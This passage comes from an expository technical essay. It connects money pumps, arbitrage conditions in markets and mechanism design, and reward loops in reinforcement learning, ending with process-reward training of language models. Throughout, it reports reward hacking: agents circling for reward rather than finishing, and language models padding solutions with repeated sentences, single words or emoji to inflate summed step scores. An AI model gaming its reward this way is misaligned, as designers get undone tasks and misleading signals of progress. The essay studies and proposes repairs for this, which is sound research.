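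The point about changed preferences is hard to answer, but the one about acting against a preference is less persuasive for machines, because a designer can build an agent that keeps to its plans. That agent will keep its money whether or not sticking to the plan is rational.

Mr. S. could also notice the pattern after one lap and refuse to trade any more. This limits his losses but does not answer the argument, because a single payment for something he could have kept for free is enough to make it work. Another response is to describe the options more finely. Perhaps the agent prefers A⁻ to B in general but not when it could have kept A. Gustafsson replies that without some limit on such distinctions, any behavior would count as consistent, and allows only distinctions that a rational agent could care about. Whether something is a cycle therefore depends on which differences count, as in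 the earlier example of the robot that returns to a room with a key.

### Does a money pump show irrationality?

To get from exploitation to irrationality, Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to do this in even one possible situation. One objection is that hardly anyone meets a trader who would exploit them this way. Gustafsson replies that whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck, and does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. The argument is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular person or program will lose money.

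Another objection is that money pumps can exploit agents with sensible preferences. Suppose a trader offers more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a little extra. An agent that wants more money seems to have a reason to accept every offer. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require accepting every offer, because if it did, an agent with foresight would see the loss coming and refuse the first one. There is still no best time to stop, so the agent gives up some sure gain whenever it stops. Gustafsson therefore treats being exploited, but not missing a gain, as a sign of irrationality.

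An undiscounted reward loop on the way to a goal has almost the same structure, since there is no best time to stop looping and finish. However, an agent that never finishes incurs no loss, because its reward keeps growing while the task remains incomplete.

### Are there coherence theorems?

In AI safety, money pumps have been part of a larger claim about how advanced agents will behave. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every outcome a number and prefers the gamble with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions, called completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Many writers have gone further and said that "coherence theorems" prove an agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it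 could have chosen.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, finds that none of the theorems these writers cite has that conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about worse strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

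Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it, but they might still have no preference. A trader could offer them the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. The owner has no preference against either trade and might make both, losing a dollar, but doesn't have to make the second. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from such losses without requiring it to act against a preference.

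Gustafsson's money pump for completeness does force the agent to pay, but it assumes decision-tree separability, which Thornley's policy violates. Another reply is that an agent that will always choose the album over the cheapened egg has in effect acquired a preference for the album, which brings its preferences closer to complete. In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic proved a small theorem about payments like p. If no loop has a positive total, and the agent would pay to exchange x for y and y for z, then it must demand payment to exchange z for x. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it excludes only cycles, which is far less than expected utility requires. The critic agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but considered the definition odd.

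Thornley's case against the larger claim is convincing, but it does not refute the argument against cyclic preferences, because Gustafsson's upfront money pump does not assume completeness. The comparison with reward loops depends only on the argument against cyclic preferences.

### Measuring the pump in shopping data

Economists look for money pumps in what people buy. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods. When the prices are 1 and 2, a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second, for 5. When the prices are 2 and 1, the consumer buys two units of the first and one of the second, also for 5. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 4. On each occasion, a trader could sell the consumer the chosen bundle for 5 and buy the other for 4, ending with no goods left over and a profit of 2.

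In general, suppose a consumer buys bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ on each of T occasions. A trader who buys the same bundles in a different order σ earns

Σ pᵗ · (xᵗ − x^σ(t))

where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. The data satisfy cyclic monotonicity if no order gives a positive profit. Lanier and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when an additive utility function U explains the purchases. This means that no other series of bundles with the same total cost or less would have given a higher sum of utilities.

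The theorem on positive loops shows where U comes from. Let the "reward" for going from bundle xˢ to bundle xᵗ be the extra amount the consumer paid for xᵗ, which is pᵗ · (xᵗ − xˢ). If no loop has a positive total, there are numbers U for which

pᵗ · (xᵗ − xˢ) ≤ U(xᵗ) − U(xˢ)

Whenever the consumer paid extra for a bundle, it was worth at least that much more. In the example, each bundle would have to be worth at least 1 more than the other.

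The size of the pump can measure how inconsistent the purchases are. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide the trader's profit from a loop by the consumer's spending on the purchases in it, which gives 20 percent in the example above. They applied this index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether a utility function can explain someone's choices, at least once. But the pumps were small, typically about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the recorded prices contained errors. However, their test tends not to reject this hypothesis, so the result is only weak evidence that the households were consistent.

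A household with 26 periods of data has more than 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on the paper, show that finding the mean or median index is computationally hard. Lanier and colleagues instead use the largest profit from reordering all the purchases, which linear programming can find. They prove that this profit equals the smallest amount of money the consumer could have wasted, whatever the utility function. It also equals the smallest possible loss of utility when utility is measured net of spending. In the example, all three amounts are 2.

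Cyclic monotonicity is stricter than the generalized axiom. A consumer whose income rises may violate it by buying more luxuries in a month when they are expensive, even if each month's purchases made the best use of that month's budget. A positive total therefore measures how far a consumer's choices depart from one particular kind of utility function, which a sensible consumer may not have.

### Who loses

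An agent that farms reward ranks its options by a single number, the expected return, so its preferences cannot be cyclic like Mr. S.'s. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that preferences over possible histories match a reward function and a discount rule exactly when they meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and one more about delay. The delivery robot that shuttles between Start and Middle consistently prefers shuttling to delivering the parcel, so a trader cannot pump it for money.

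The designer is the one at risk. A reward function is a standing list of offers, such as 1 for moving to Middle and 0 for moving back. The robot gains reward on every lap of this loop, so it keeps going around, as the department head keeps taking payments from Mr. S. If the reward were cash, such as a cleaner's fee per load of dirt, the owner would be poorer after every lap. In training the reward is only a number, so the owner loses what the number stood for. The parcel stays undelivered, and the robot uses up time and electricity.

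A designer can be in this position without having cyclic preferences. The parcel's owner may simply want it delivered, and the fault is that the offers do not match that goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from a designer's goals for a separate agent. Money-pump arguments are about one party with conflicting preferences, while reward farming needs two parties and a reward that fails to represent what one of them wants.

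The same arithmetic, including the theorem on positive loops, applies to money pumps and reward farming. But the charge of irrationality does not apply to the farming agent, because it is doing what its reward function rewards. Foresight helps an agent with cyclic preferences escape simple pumps, whereas it helps a reward-maximizing agent find loops that yield net reward. Mr. S. can also refuse the next trade, while an automatic reward function keeps giving reward until someone notices.

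Discounting is another difference. A trader can profit from any loop with a positive total, but an agent that discounts its rewards will farm a loop only if farming it is worth more than doing the task.

### Scores from pairwise comparisons

The human judgments used to train a reward model are sometimes cyclic. An annotator could, like Mr. S., choose the clearer of two answers when they are about equally accurate, but the more accurate one when their accuracy differs a lot. Judgments from different annotators can also form a cycle when combined, even if each annotator is consistent.

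A reward model cannot represent such a cycle if it uses the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to learn from pairwise comparisons. It gives every item x a score s(x) and sets the probability that a judge prefers x to y at

1/(1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

If each item x has a score s(x), the logarithm of the odds that judges prefer x to y is modeled as s(x) − s(y). These differences telescope, so they add up to 0 around any loop. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. The logarithm of the odds is then 0.85 for each pair, which adds up to 2.54 around the loop instead of 0. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three items the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, just as it would for a three-way tie.

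HodgeRank, the method in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), keeps the part that a ranking leaves out. It starts with the margin by which judges prefer one item to another and finds the scores whose differences fit the margins best, by least squares. The rest is cyclic. Here is an example with three items:

| Comparison | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
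| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ranking part comes from scores of 2/3 for A and −1/3 for both B and C. It accounts for only 2 of the 14 total squared margins, so a designer should not trust A's first place much. A reward without discounting splits in the same way into gradient and circulating parts. With more items, HodgeRank also separates cycles among three items from longer cycles that arise where comparisons are missing. The longer cycles resemble the ring of rooms around a courtyard, where checking small detours did not reveal the profit from a full lap.

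Preferences without cycles can still produce rewards that make an agent go in circles. Suppose annotators compare pictures of the delivery robot, and the scores fitted to their choices are 0 for Start, 1 for Middle and 5 for Goal. The scores put the states in the right order, without any cycle. But if the robot earns a state's score each time it arrives there, it earns 1 for moving to Middle, 0 for going back to Start and 5 for reaching Goal, which are the same rewards that made it loop at γ = 0.95.

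The comparisons do not determine whether the robot will loop. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves all the differences the same, so the model fits the data equally well. The robot now earns 0 for reaching Middle, −1 for returning to Start and 4 for reaching Goal. With the same discount factor, shuttling forever is worth −9.74 and delivering is worth 3.80, so the robot delivers the parcel. Comparing longer clips does not help if they all have the same length, as they did in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, because adding a constant to every score changes both clips' totals by the same amount.

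Someone who valued the three states at 0, 1 and 5 would pay at most 1 to move the robot from Start to Middle, and would want at least 1 to let it go back. Potential-based shaping without discounting similarly rewards the robot for the change in score, so the robot gains 1 for moving from Start to Middle and loses 1 for going back. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these rewards.

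## No-arbitrage conditions in markets and mechanism design

A list of exchange rates, like a reward function, is a set of standing offers. A trader who finds a loop of currency swaps that ends with more money than it started with can repeat it for as long as the rates stay the same. This is an example of arbitrage, a set of trades that guarantees a profit. Economists have worked out which prices rule out arbitrage. Their conditions are versions of the theorem on positive loops, extended to trades with fees, prices that change after every trade, and participants who may lie.

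### Three exchange rates

Suppose one unit of currency A buys 0.90 units of B, one unit of B buys 0.90 units of C, and one unit of C buys 1.25 units of A. A trader who starts with 100 units of A gets 90 of B, then 81 of C, then 101.25 of A. The three rates multiply to 1.0125, so each trip around the cycle earns 1.25 percent.

Exchange rates multiply along a path, whereas rewards add up, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the three rates are −0.10536, −0.10536 and 0.22314, which add up to 0.01242. The trader profits because this cycle sum is positive.

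If one unit of C bought only 1/0.81 units of A, or about 1.235, the sum would be 0. All three rates would then follow from one list of prices, with A at 1, B at 1.111 and C at 1.235. Each rate would be the price of the currency sold divided by the price of the currency bought. Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction, so the potential of a currency is the negative logarithm of its price.

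Ellerman (2019) traces this result to Augustin Cournot, who found in 1838 that such prices exist exactly when the rates multiply to one around every cycle. Gustav Kirchhoff's 1847 law for electrical circuits is the additive version, in which voltages are differences in potential exactly when they add up to zero around every cycle. Ellerman also compares the result with the theorem about conservative fields in calculus. If rates come from prices, are path-independent, or are free of arbitrage, then they have all three properties.

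Ten currencies form 45 pairs, but if the rates are consistent, nine prices determine all 45 exchange rates, with the tenth currency's price set to 1. The absence of arbitrage does not determine those nine prices. According to *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (1994), the cash flows between countries can determine them, because for given flows only one arbitrage-free system of rates balances every country's payments.

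### Fees as a defense

Now suppose the dealers charge 0.5 percent on each trade. The trader's 100 units of A become 101.25 × 0.995³, or about 99.74, so the lap loses money. The opposite direction returns only about 97.29. The rates still do not come from one list of prices, but nobody can profit from the inconsistency.

Safety therefore requires only that every cycle sum be zero or less. By the theorem on positive loops, this holds when there is a list of prices such that no rate, after the fee, gives the trader more than those prices would.

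The smallest fee that stops the loop is about 0.41 percent per trade, which matches the loop's average logarithm per trade of 0.00414. More generally, a fee protects dealers whose rates are slightly wrong. If every rate is within 0.4 percent of a consistent one, a fee of 0.5 percent makes loops of any length unprofitable, because the fee on each trade is larger than the most a trader can gain from the error in its rate. The drawback is that a tourist who changes money once pays the same fee per trade as someone hunting for loops. A penalty per step in a reward function has the same drawback, since it also applies to useful moves.

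### A market maker for predictions

Currency dealers can change their rates when they notice a mistake. An automated market maker is a program that quotes prices by a fixed rule and accepts every trade at those prices, so its rule has to be safe from arbitrage from the start. Prediction markets use these programs to sell shares that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. A price of 0.62 is then an estimate that the event has a 62 percent chance of happening.

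A market-making program is easy to exploit if it fills each order at the price showing when the order arrives. Suppose the price starts at 0.50, rises to 0.62 after someone buys 50 shares and falls back to 0.50 after someone sells 50. A trader can buy 50 shares for 25, sell them for 31 and repeat the cycle, making 6 each time.

Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, start from the requirement that splitting a purchase into parts must not change its cost. They prove that this path independence alone implies that every trade costs

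C(after) − C(before)

for some function C of the number of shares sold so far. For the proof, let C(q) be the cost of buying the bundle q when nobody has bought anything yet, so that buying nothing costs nothing. Buying q and then r must cost as much as buying both at once, so the cost of r after q is C(q + r) − C(q). If there were several earlier purchases, the same argument merges the new purchase with the latest one, then merges the result with the one before, and so on. Only the total number of shares sold matters, not the order of the trades.

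The best-known rule of this kind is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. For an event that either happens or does not, with q₁ Yes shares and q₂ No shares sold, it uses

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The number b controls how quickly prices move. The price of the next small fraction of a Yes share is e^(q₁/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. This C is not 0 when no shares have been sold, but only differences in C affect what anyone pays. With b = 100 and no No shares sold, the values are:

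| Yes shares sold | C | Price of a Yes share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.315 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 82.594 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 97.408 | 0.62 |

Starting from even odds, 50 shares cost 97.408 − 69.315, or 28.09. Buying them in two lots of 25 costs 13.28 and then 14.81, which is also 28.09. Selling all 50 back returns 28.09, so a round trip earns nothing. The careless rule moved the price the same way but charged the old price for the whole order, whereas Hanson's rule raises the price charged continuously as the order is filled.

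The market maker can still lose money. If the event happens after it has sold those 50 shares, it pays out 50 and has received only 28.09. But C is always at least as large as the number of winning shares, so the loss cannot exceed the starting value of C, which is 69.31. A larger b makes the price steadier and raises this maximum loss in proportion. Abernethy and colleagues prove that all the market makers they study have a trade-off of this kind. The operator accepts a limited loss in exchange for the information in the traders' bets.

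### What path independence leaves open

Path independence prevents a trader from profiting on a round trip, but it does not rule out other sure profits. Suppose a market maker always sells Yes and No shares for 0.40 each. Its cost function is 0.4(q₁ + q₂), so it is path-independent. Yet anyone can buy one share of each for 0.80 and make a sure profit, because one of the two must pay 1. The profit comes from the final settlement rather than a loop, much as a potential left over at the end of an episode can change which policy is best. Abernethy and colleagues therefore require no arbitrage as a separate condition, which in this market means that the prices of Yes and No must add up to 1.

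A limit on prices creates another problem. If the price of a Yes share can never rise above 0.90, traders who learn that the event is certain can buy any number of shares for at most 0.90 each and collect 1 per share. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the market maker's possible loss is unlimited whenever its prices cannot reach one of the possible payoffs. Here too the cost function allows traders to profit without making a loop, since each further purchase adds to their gain.

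A market maker can sometimes permit arbitrage at no extra risk. Abernethy and colleagues show that if prices start inside the consistent range, letting them move outside it does not raise the limit on the market maker's loss. A trader who pushes prices out of the range overpays, and that overpayment funds the sure profit the next trader earns by pushing prices back.

They use this freedom for bets on which of two horses will finish ahead of the other. Consider the bets that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. At least one of them pays in any finishing order. If each costs 0.30, a trader can buy all three for 0.90 and be sure of getting back at least 1. Their market rules out such prices by requiring the three bets around every triangle of horses to cost at least 1 in total. For up to four horses, this requirement and two simpler ones exclude all arbitrage. A counterexample with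 13 horses shows that prices in larger fields can meet all three requirements and still allow arbitrage, a gap like the one in the example of the rooms around a courtyard. Finding every inconsistency is computationally hard.

### Exchanges with an invariant

Cryptocurrency exchanges use automated market makers too, but these usually swap one asset for another from a shared pool. Depositors supply the pool, and a program on a blockchain determines which trades are accepted. In the common design, described in *Improved Price Oracles* (Angeris and Chitra, 2020), the program accepts a trade only if it leaves some function of the reserves unchanged. The exchange Uniswap popularized one such function, the product of the two reserves.

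Suppose a pool holds 100 units each of A and B, and trades must keep the product of the two amounts at 10,000. A trader who deposits 25 units of A can take out 20 units of B, since 125 × 80 = 10,000. Returning the 20 units of B gets the 25 units of A back. *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (Schlegel, Kwaśnicki and Mamageishvili, 2022) shows that this design is equivalent to a cost function. If the function of the reserves measures the value of the pool's holdings, the cost of a trade is the value the pool loses.

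With a fee of 0.3 percent, the program excludes 0.3 percent of each deposit when it checks the product. The trader's 25 units of A now count as 24.925, which buys 19.95 units of B. Swapping those back returns 24.88 units of A, so the trader loses 0.12 units of A on the round trip. The pool gains those 0.12 units and ends with the same amount of B, so the product rises to about 10,012.

The fee breaks exact path independence. Depositing the 25 units in two halves yields 19.949 units of B, while a single deposit yields 19.952. *All AMMs are CFMMs. All DeFi markets have invariants* (Lee, 2023) quotes an early observation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that a fee breaks path independence only in ways that favor the market maker.

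Lee turns this observation into a theorem that covers almost any decentralized market. Such a market is arbitrage-free if and only if it has an increasing invariant. Arbitrage here means a series of transactions that leaves the market in a worse state than before. An invariant is a function of the market's state that stays the same in every transaction that can be undone and rises in every transaction that cannot. It is increasing if its value is higher in a better state, such as one with more of some asset and no less of any other.

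A market with an increasing invariant is arbitrage-free. No transaction lowers the invariant, and every worse state has a lower one, so no series of transactions can reach a worse state. The converse needs two assumptions, which Lee argues hold in practice. The market must satisfy a technical continuity condition, as every market run by a computer does, and it must be able to accept donations. A known result about ordered sets then gives an invariant. A donation can turn any state into any better one, and no transactions in an arbitrage-free market can undo that change. Because the change is irreversible, the better state must have a higher invariant, so the invariant is increasing.

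An invariant constrains the whole pool in the same way that the bounding potential constrains rewards. It can only move in one direction, which is enough to stop a trader from draining the pool a little at a time, even though it doesn't fix the exact profit or loss on each trade.

The guarantee covers only the transactions that the designer has included. For example, the product is no longer an invariant if depositors can withdraw their assets, because taking out half of both reserves cuts it to a quarter even though nobody has cheated anyone. Lee restores the guarantee by dividing the product by the square of the number of ownership shares, which also falls to a quarter when half the shares disappear.

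A larger gap is that traders can also use other exchanges. Suppose the pool holds 100 units of each asset and charges no fee, and the price of A elsewhere rises to 1.21 units of B. A trader can buy 9.09 units of A from the pool for 10 units of B, then sell them elsewhere for 11. The product of the reserves has not changed, but the depositors are 1 unit of B worse off than if they had kept their assets out of the pool. Park (2022) considers this pricing rule economically flawed because it creates arbitrage opportunities that impose costs on traders and depositors, and proposes a different one. Angeris and Chitra value the same trades because they bring the pool's price into line with prices elsewhere, which lets other programs use it as a source of information. The trades both correct the price and cost the depositors money, so trading fees have to make up for the loss.

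Loops can also run through several pools. *Defensive Rebalancing for Automated Market Makers* (Devorsetz and Herlihy, 2026) gives an example of three pools whose prices are inconsistent, so a circular trade makes a profit. To remove this opportunity, the pools transfer assets directly to one another, outside their normal trading rules. Afterwards, no circular trade is profitable, and a measure of each pool's liquidity has risen from 3 to 4. The pools keep the gain that an arbitrageur could have taken.

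### Truthful mechanisms

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, the same condition determines whether a mechanism can give people a reason to tell the truth. In a mechanism, such as an auction, participants report private information, and a rule turns their reports into outcomes and payments. A participant's type is their private information, such as how much each outcome is worth to them. The mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by reporting a type other than their own.

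Let x(t) be the outcome for a participant who reports type t, let p(t) be the payment, and let v_t be the value that type t places on an outcome. Type t has no reason to report t′ if

v_t(x(t)) − p(t) ≥ v_t(x(t′)) − p(t′)

or, rearranged,

p(t) − p(t′) ≤ v_t(x(t)) − v_t(x(t′))

The right-hand side is the value that type t would lose by taking the outcome meant for t′. If we treat this loss as the length of a link from t′ to t, the inequality means that p(t) is at most p(t′) plus that length, so the payments serve as a potential.

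In 1987, the economist Jean-Charles Rochet proved that payments can make a rule truthful if and only if no cycle in this graph of types has a negative total length. This is cyclic monotonicity, the same condition that determines whether an additive utility function can explain a shopper's purchases. When the condition holds, we can fix any type as a starting point and charge each type the length of the shortest path to it. The shortest path to t is no longer than any path to t that goes through t′, as the inequality requires. If a cycle has negative length, each trip around it shortens the path, so no shortest path exists.

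Suppose type 1 values outcome a at 10 and outcome b at 6, and the rule gives it a. Type 2 values a at 9 and b at 7, and the rule gives it b. Type 1 would lose 4 in value by switching to b, so a can cost at most 4 more than b. Type 2 would gain 2 in value by switching to a, so a must cost at least 2 more than b. Any price gap between 2 and 4 works. The two links have lengths 4 and −2, so the cycle has length 2. Shortest paths from type 2 give a gap of 4, and shortest paths from type 1 give a gap of 2.

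Now suppose type 2 values a at 12. It would gain 5 from getting a instead of b, so a must cost at least 5 more than b to stop it from lying. Type 1 will still pay at most 4 more. The cycle's length is 4 − 5 = −1, so no payments can keep both types truthful. The rule gives a to the wrong type, since swapping the outcomes would raise their combined value from 17 to 18.

Checking pairs of types is not enough in general. Suppose the rule gives types 1, 2 and 3 the outcomes a, b and c, and each type values its own outcome at 5. Type 2 values a at 6, type 3 values b at 6, and type 1 values c at 6. Every other value is 3. The two links between any pair of types have lengths −1 and 2, which sum to 1, so every pair passes. But the full cycle has length −3, and no prices work, because a would have to cost at least 1 more than b, b at least 1 more than c, and c at least 1 more than a.

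Checking pairs is enough when a bidder's private information, or signal, is a single number that measures how much they want an item. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) states the condition for auctions in which one bidder's signal affects what the item is worth to others. Truthful payments exist if and only if raising a bidder's signal, with the other signals fixed, never makes that bidder less likely to win.

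They repeat a drilling-rights example that fails this condition. Oil sells for 4 per unit. Firm 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, while firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. Only firm 1 knows the size of the field, s, so the rights are worth 2s − 1 to firm 1 and 3s − 2 to firm 2. Firm 1 should win a field smaller than 1 unit, and firm 2 should win a larger one.

Suppose the field holds either 0.8 or 2 units. With 0.8 units, the rights are worth 0.6 to firm 1, so the price can be at most 0.6 more than firm 1 pays when it loses. With 2 units, they are worth 3, so the price must be at least 3 more to stop firm 1 from pretending that the field is small. The cycle has length 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, which is negative, so no payments can make the efficient rule truthful.

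When this happens, the designer has to change the rule for choosing outcomes. Eden and colleagues randomly divide the bidders into possible winners and certain losers. The auction estimates what the item is worth to each possible winner using only that bidder's own signal and the losers' signals, so no possible winner can affect the estimate for a rival. This gives up some efficiency in return for truthful reports. For valuations in which a signal matters less when the other signals are high, Eden and colleagues prove that the auction achieves on average at least a quarter of the best possible total value.

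### Ghost arbitrage in a learned market

These conditions all assume that someone has written down the prices or the rule. When a neural network predicts prices, its errors can create arbitrage that does not exist in the real market. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) calls the resulting profit "ghost arbitrage" and studies it using options.

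A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on a given date. Suppose options with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 12, 8 and 3. A trader can buy the first and third and sell two of the second, for a total cost of 12 + 3 − 16 = −1. The trader receives 1 at once and cannot lose money later, whatever the asset's price. To exclude such profits, the middle option must cost no more than the average of the other two. An option with a later date must also cost at least as much as one with the same strike and an earlier date.

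Zhang built a program that generates artificial option data that always satisfy these conditions. A neural network then learned to predict the next set of data from earlier ones. Its training penalized prediction errors but not violations of the conditions, and its predictions violated them slightly. Data that satisfy the conditions form a convex set, so an average of such data also satisfies them. A perfect predictor of the average would therefore have created no arbitrage, and the violations came from the network's imperfect fit. The trading agents were trained with PPO and interacted only with the network.

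Zhang separates the two sources of profit by finding the consistent data closest to the network's prediction. The profit that a trade would make on the consistent data is legitimate, and the rest is ghost arbitrage. The main theorem is that if some simple strategy already earns nearly the most legitimate profit possible, any agent that earns clearly more must get the excess from ghost arbitrage. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it correctly identifies the incentive. Once the legitimate profit runs out, training can improve the score only through the network's errors.

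The experiments do not show agents profiting in this way. Zhang trained one agent on profit alone and others with a penalty for steps where the predicted data were inconsistent, using four different penalty weights.

| Strategy | Average profit per step | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on profit alone | −0.0022 | 0.00699 |
| Agent with penalty weight 5 | −0.0202 | 0.00647 |
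| Agent with penalty weight 10 | −0.0175 | 0.00371 |
| Agent with penalty weight 20 | −0.0204 | 0.00396 |
| Agent with penalty weight 40 | −0.0092 | 0.00474 |
| Never trading | 0.0191 | 0.00550 |
| Following the trend in volatility | 0.0146 | 0.00534 |

Every trained agent lost money on average, whereas never trading made a profit from the initial position. The agents could have chosen never to trade, so training had not found even this simple policy. The agent trained on profit alone spent its time where the data were more inconsistent, which fits the idea that it was drawn to the network's errors. But the results do not report ghost arbitrage separately from legitimate profit, and one agent's higher average could have other causes.

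The penalties reduced inconsistency by up to 47 percent, and every penalized agent earned less than the unpenalized one. Another of Zhang's theorems predicts that a heavier penalty can only lower the profit of the best policy. But in the experiments, the agent with the heaviest penalty lost less than the other penalized agents, which again suggests that the agents were far from their best policies. The study used artificial data and a single training run for each setting, so differences between the agents may be due to chance.

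Zhang recommends replacing each prediction with the closest consistent data before calculating the profit, but did not test this. The replacement would remove ghost arbitrage by definition. The corrected prices could still be wrong, and an agent could still profit from a forecast that is consistent but too optimistic. Potential-based shaping has the same limit when the potential is inaccurate.

### Five versions of one condition

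The theorem on positive loops applies to rewards, preferences, currencies, market makers and mechanisms. In each case, a potential exists when no cycle produces a net gain.

| Setting | Nodes | Edges | Potential | What a bad cycle means | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition rewards | States of the environment | Reward for a move | Estimated progress | The agent can collect reward without finishing | The designer, whose task stays undone |
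| Money pumps | Options | The most an agent would pay for a swap | Value of each option | A trader can charge for a round trip | The agent with cyclic preferences |
| Currencies | Currencies | Logarithm of the exchange rate after fees | Logarithm of the price, with a minus sign | A round trip makes a sure profit | The dealers who quote the rates |
| Market makers | Shares sold or reserves held | Money the trader receives | Cost function, with a minus sign | A round trip drains the market maker | The operator or the depositors |
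| Mechanisms | Types a participant can report | Value lost by taking another type's outcome | Payments | No payments make the rule truthful | The designer, who must give up the rule |

Bad cycles have a positive total in the first four rows and a negative total in the last row, where each link measures a loss instead of a gain.

A cycle of types is a chain of comparisons between possible participants. If the cycle is negative, the requirements on the payments contradict one another, so some type will lie whatever the designer charges. Each participant reports only once, so no one can collect money repeatedly by going around the cycle.

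Rewards also differ from the other four cases because they are discounted. A trader can complete three currency swaps in seconds and doesn't need to discount the last one, so the logarithms of the exchange rates add up directly. A designer who copied the market maker's rule into a discounted task would leave out the discount factor γ that potential-based shaping needs.

In markets, exploiting an arbitrage loop tends to eliminate it. When a trader swaps A for B, B for C and C for A, the demand shifts each exchange rate in the direction that reduces the profit, until enough laps have removed it entirely. A fixed reward function doesn't adjust in this way, so an agent gets as much reward for the hundredth lap as for the first.

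A market maker also has a record of every share it has sold, so it can calculate C before and after each trade without error. A reward model has to estimate the state of the world from camera images or text, and it may incorrectly estimate that a parcel has moved when only the light has changed.

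## Repeated steps in language-model training

If the state is all the text so far, a language model can never return to an earlier state, because each step adds text. But it can still write the same sentence three hundred times and collect a reward for every copy.

Text gets longer with each step, but the model can write the same kind of step again for about the same reward. It therefore makes sense to define a loop in text as a return to a situation that the reward model scores about the same as an earlier one. Whether a text contains a loop then depends on the reward model as well as the text. If a sentence scores 0 from its third appearance on, the model gains nothing by writing it more than twice. If every paraphrase of the sentence earns the full score, the model can continue the loop by rewording the sentence each time.

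Process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a language model's work, make such loops likely. Each score is usually an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. If the reward is the sum of the scores, ten steps that each score 0.9 earn 9, and a hundred earn 90. Every score is positive, so every loop has a positive cycle sum. This happens even when the reward model makes no mistakes, because a correct step is still correct when the language model repeats it.

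### Adding up step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem while training small language models on mathematics. When they rewarded only correct final answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 24.9 to 30.6 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. When they added a process reward model's score for every step, the same model solved only 11.2 percent after its first pass through the training problems, and then got worse.

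The solutions had grown longer without making progress. In one, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It began with sensible headings such as "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but by the end its steps consisted of single words or an emoji. The whole solution earned a reward of 146.42. The reward model gave the emoji 0.20 and the step "nothing" 0.13, so it rated both as probably wrong, but each still earned the model more than stopping would have.

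The researchers' method of labeling training data may also have helped useless steps. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An irrelevant remark would rarely change whether an attempt succeeded, so it would usually get the same label as the work before it.

Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by adding meaningless steps at the end, repeating a step in the middle or repeating the last sentence. Summing the scores strongly favored the first two kinds of padding, even with a penalty for each step. Dividing the scores by the number of steps did not solve the problem either, because a solution with enough copies of the last sentence still earned more than the original.

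A year later, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) measured the repetition directly in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on step scores alone, using either an ordinary process reward model or one that learns to rank steps. They calculated repetition as the share of two-word or three-word sequences that had already appeared in the text, whichever was larger. With both reward models, the reward rose quickly, repetition climbed almost to its maximum of 1, and accuracy fell. In one example, the model works through most of a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms" until only fragments of the sentence are left.

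Both studies found loops that fit the definition. The model kept writing steps that earned a positive score, and only the length limit stopped the total from growing.

### The Clip and Delta repairs

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, replaces a score p with

min(p − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. A step that scores above η earns 0, and a weaker step loses reward. No reward is ever positive, so no loop can have a positive sum. In terms of the theorem on positive loops, a potential that is the same for every text satisfies the condition. Repeating a good step costs nothing under Clip, but it no longer earns anything.

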